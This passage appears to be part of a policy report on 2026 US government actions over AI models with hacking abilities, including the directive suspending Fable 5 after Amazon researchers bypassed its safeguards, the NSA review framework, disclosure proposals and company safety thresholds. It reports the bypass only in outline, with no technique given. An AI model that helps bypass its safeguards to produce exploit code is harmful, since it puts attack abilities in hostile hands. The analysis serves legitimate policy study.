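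The Five Eyes alliance, which links the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published its joint warning about the coming months on 22 June, while both models were offline. The directive had been issued ten days earlier, so the warning could not have prompted it. "Coming months" is too vague a deadline to score the warning's accuracy, but the warning could still justify simple measures, such as installing updates sooner.

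Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The following week, it approved a wide launch of GPT-5.6.

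### Was the June directive justified?

A report by Amazon researchers led officials to fear that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, anyone could have had hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

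Under the cost-loss rule, the government had a reasonable case for acting without proof that an attack was coming or that the bypass would work for more than a few tasks. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. When the government learned of a bypass three days after launch, it could reasonably worry that others would follow. The restrictions were also temporary, and while they were in force Anthropic improved its safeguards. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

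Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, without anyone finding a universal jailbreak.

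Anthropic later tested what the bypass had added and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the risk that the Amazon report described, and the directive fails the cost-loss test at any probability of attack.

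The directive also took tools away from defenders. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which they had been using to find flaws. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access. A full assessment would weigh this loss of protection against any harm the directive prevented.

Its legal basis was also uncertain. A Harvard Law Review essay calls the export regulations "a strained fit". One obstacle is that in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have created a category covering model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

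Some critics doubted the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government hadn't based it on a formal test or agreed threshold, and said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on military uses. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, strongly criticizes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

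Anthropic's evidence is more detailed than the government's, but Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran the comparison itself. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a reply explaining what else it feared. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials.

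On the public evidence, a pause of a few days to check the report would have been defensible, but keeping Fable 5's controls in place for 18 days is much harder to justify. Testing whether other models could do the same things should have taken far less time. Secret intelligence could change this judgement, for example if officials knew that a foreign service had a much broader bypass.

### What the tests caused

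Anthropic's testing clearly led to the April restrictions, since no law required them and no attack with the model had forced the company to act. The test findings also helped produce the executive order, since the White House meetings were partly about Mythos Preview. But they didn't determine what the order contained, and a different administration could have responded to them with a law or not responded at all. Worries about competitiveness delayed the order, the review period shrank from 90 days to 30, and access stayed voluntary.

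The directive, by contrast, was triggered by a weakness that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards, not by a new ability in the underlying model. Anthropic's earlier warning still mattered because it explained why a failure of the safeguards might be serious. Politics may also have affected the government's choice of response. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If so, the directive may have been partly a response to his resistance.

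OpenAI's experience suggests that the government wasn't only punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had a better relationship with the administration, but officials still asked it to restrict GPT-5.6, even though the company said the model had not reached the "critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). Officials either were using a stricter threshold than OpenAI's or did not yet have one because they were still building their testing process.

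The government moved faster than the Pentagon did after Eligible Receiver 97. It signed the order about two months after Anthropic's warning, whereas the Joint Chiefs took 13 months to decide on a task force. The government also acted before a disaster occurred, which is a point against Betts's view. But the speed came partly from improvisation. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, called the June response a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*).

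### The NSA process since August

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August it discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it did not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The Next Web reports that the framework itself is not classified, but only participating companies were to see the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could.

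A company can refuse to hand over an unreleased model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The agency may also keep the result from the developer, according to Breaking Defense (2026). There are good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test, but there is less obvious reason to hide how many models were tested or how long each review took.

On 4 August, the White House told developers about the exclusion of open-weight models. The same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI. He argued that conventional regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. He called instead for a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information (Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

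Regulation can be too slow, but the exclusion covers the models for which advance notice matters most. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and cheap open models played a part in the autumn attacks.

The NSA deputy director's remarks in late August did not establish that the programme was fully operating. The next important release was OpenAI's Astra, in early September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed the model for more tests after its August warning. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its critical level for hacking, and the company limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. On this account, OpenAI delayed the model because of its own finding, so the launch is not evidence that the NSA's process works.

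On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for disclosure of the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reports. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

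In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters because the public would lose one of the few government testers that publish their results if American rules cut off AISI's access to unreleased models.

VandeHei's December report is still the only public sign that the NSA's work delays releases. Without a list of reviews, outsiders cannot work out how often the agency warned correctly, how often it raised a false alarm, or what happened afterwards.

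### Ways to tie action to a warning

A rule agreed in advance can stop decision-makers from ignoring an inconvenient warning or from overreacting. Existing rules and proposals differ in who learns of a danger and whether anyone then has to act.

| Arrangement | Who is told | What must follow | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company capability thresholds | Company leaders, and others if the company chooses | Stronger safeguards or a limited release, under the company's policy | The company interprets the results and can change the policy |
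| State reporting laws | State officials; the public sees the company's safety framework | A report of each critical safety incident by a deadline | The deadline starts only after an incident; federal agencies may challenge the law |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other federal bodies | Nothing, though the government may test the model for up to 30 days | The developer can decline; the programme excludes open-weight models |
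| Coordinated disclosure | A government coordinator, then defenders | The coordinator assesses the report and passes on serious ones | Finders may not report, and defenders may not respond |
| Threat fusion centre | Cleared staff from companies and intelligence agencies | A joint assessment and, in a crisis, a warning | Security clearances, export and competition law, and distrust |
| Bills before Congress | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations, with a power to block dangerous models | Congress or the president may reject them |

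Company thresholds work fastest because the people who run the tests can report the results directly to the people who control the release. They led to Anthropic's safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI's delay of Astra. But a company mostly protects itself and its own users, and banks and hospitals may learn of the danger only when the company decides to tell them.

State laws make some information public but give little early warning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already requires frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. These reports can help later victims, but they come after something has gone wrong. The laws may also face federal opposition, since Ropes & Gray notes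 that Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulations.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) propose a different trigger, the discovery of a dual-use capability, meaning one that people can use for good or harm. A developer or outside tester who found one would report it to a government coordinator, who would judge how serious it was and pass the report to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. The idea comes from cyber security, where researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to release a fix.

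The encryption warning of December 2026 followed roughly this path. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government, and the NSA then advised operators. The warning worked well partly because a replacement for the weakened encryption already existed. Many dangerous capabilities have no such fix. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, a coordinator could alert public health agencies and firms that sell synthetic DNA, but none of them could remove the danger alone.

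Companies can see what their models do and what suspicious users ask, while intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to obtain weapons. Disclosure alone does not bring this information together. Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would let cleared staff from both sides combine it and run classified tests based on real threats. This would give offensive units some of the evidence about intent that they lack, and provide some of what advocates of net assessment want.

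Companies would share dangerous prompts, test findings and patterns of suspicious behaviour, but not identifiable user records. Agencies would share intelligence with the most sensitive details removed. Hersman would start with biological weapons, because the government and AI companies have no established way to exchange information about them. At present, she argues, a company that passes on a finding about weapons could break export-control law, so staying silent is often safer. She proposes legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and a firewall to stop the government from using what they share to punish them.

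The firewall is the most debatable part of her plan. Companies are unlikely to share bad news if it can lead to a ban, and they have had reason to worry since June, when one research report led to the withdrawal of two models. But if officials could never act on what they learned at the centre, a company could report a serious danger and release the model anyway. A possible compromise is to ban fines based on shared information but allow a short hold on a release, with a right of appeal.

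Only the bills in Congress would give the government a clear legal power to stop a release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases by requiring approval before a developer launches an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If open models trail the frontier by four to six months, they could match today's best models in a third of that time or less.

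Industry may oppose these bills less than one would expect. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and court review. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) warned that the June order had already created an involuntary licensing system in practice. People who disagree about how much regulation is needed can still agree that officials should have to explain why they block a model.

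A law would also need a way to judge safeguards, because the dispute in June was about a bypass. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners are drafting a scale that scores each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The comparison with existing tools is especially useful because it helps estimate how much of the loss a restriction could remove. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low. Someone independent should do the scoring, since developers have an interest in a low score.

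### Do thresholds survive being reached?

Critics object that a company will rewrite its thresholds when they become inconvenient, and there is some evidence for this. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that came with them. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders who had or could get lasting access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Anthropic may have concluded that the old requirement was unrealistic, but it made the change just as the requirement was about to apply.

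In February 2026 Anthropic made a larger change when, according to TIME, it dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The company argued that it would achieve little by stopping while its competitors continued. OpenAI had prepared for the same problem in April 2025 by revising its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A promise that depends on what rivals do is weakest when several companies reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, as happened with hacking in 2026.

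Governments can also depart from their own rules. The June order ruled out using its voluntary framework to create compulsory approval, but ten days later the administration issued a directive under a different law to force two models off the market. The directive was stricter than the order, so changing the rules does not always favour developers.

But companies have also kept to their thresholds. When Astra approached OpenAI's critical level, the company announced the problem, delayed the release and restricted the most dangerous abilities rather than redefine the level. Anthropic applied its safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. In both cases the company could follow its policy and still sell the model, so neither case shows what a company would do if its policy required it to give up a major product.

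Some thresholds ought to change. A test that every new model passes no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, and a threshold based on it would trigger safeguards regardless of the real risk. But it is hard to tell a sensible correction from an excuse. It helps to know whether the company announced the change before it had the new model's results, and whether the model would have triggered safeguards under the old threshold.

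One restriction would remove much of the temptation to loosen thresholds. A developer could tighten a threshold at any time, but a looser one would apply only to models whose training began after the developer published the change. If Anthropic had followed this rule in May 2025, it would have had to hold Claude Opus 4 to the original security standard or announce publicly that it was making an exception.
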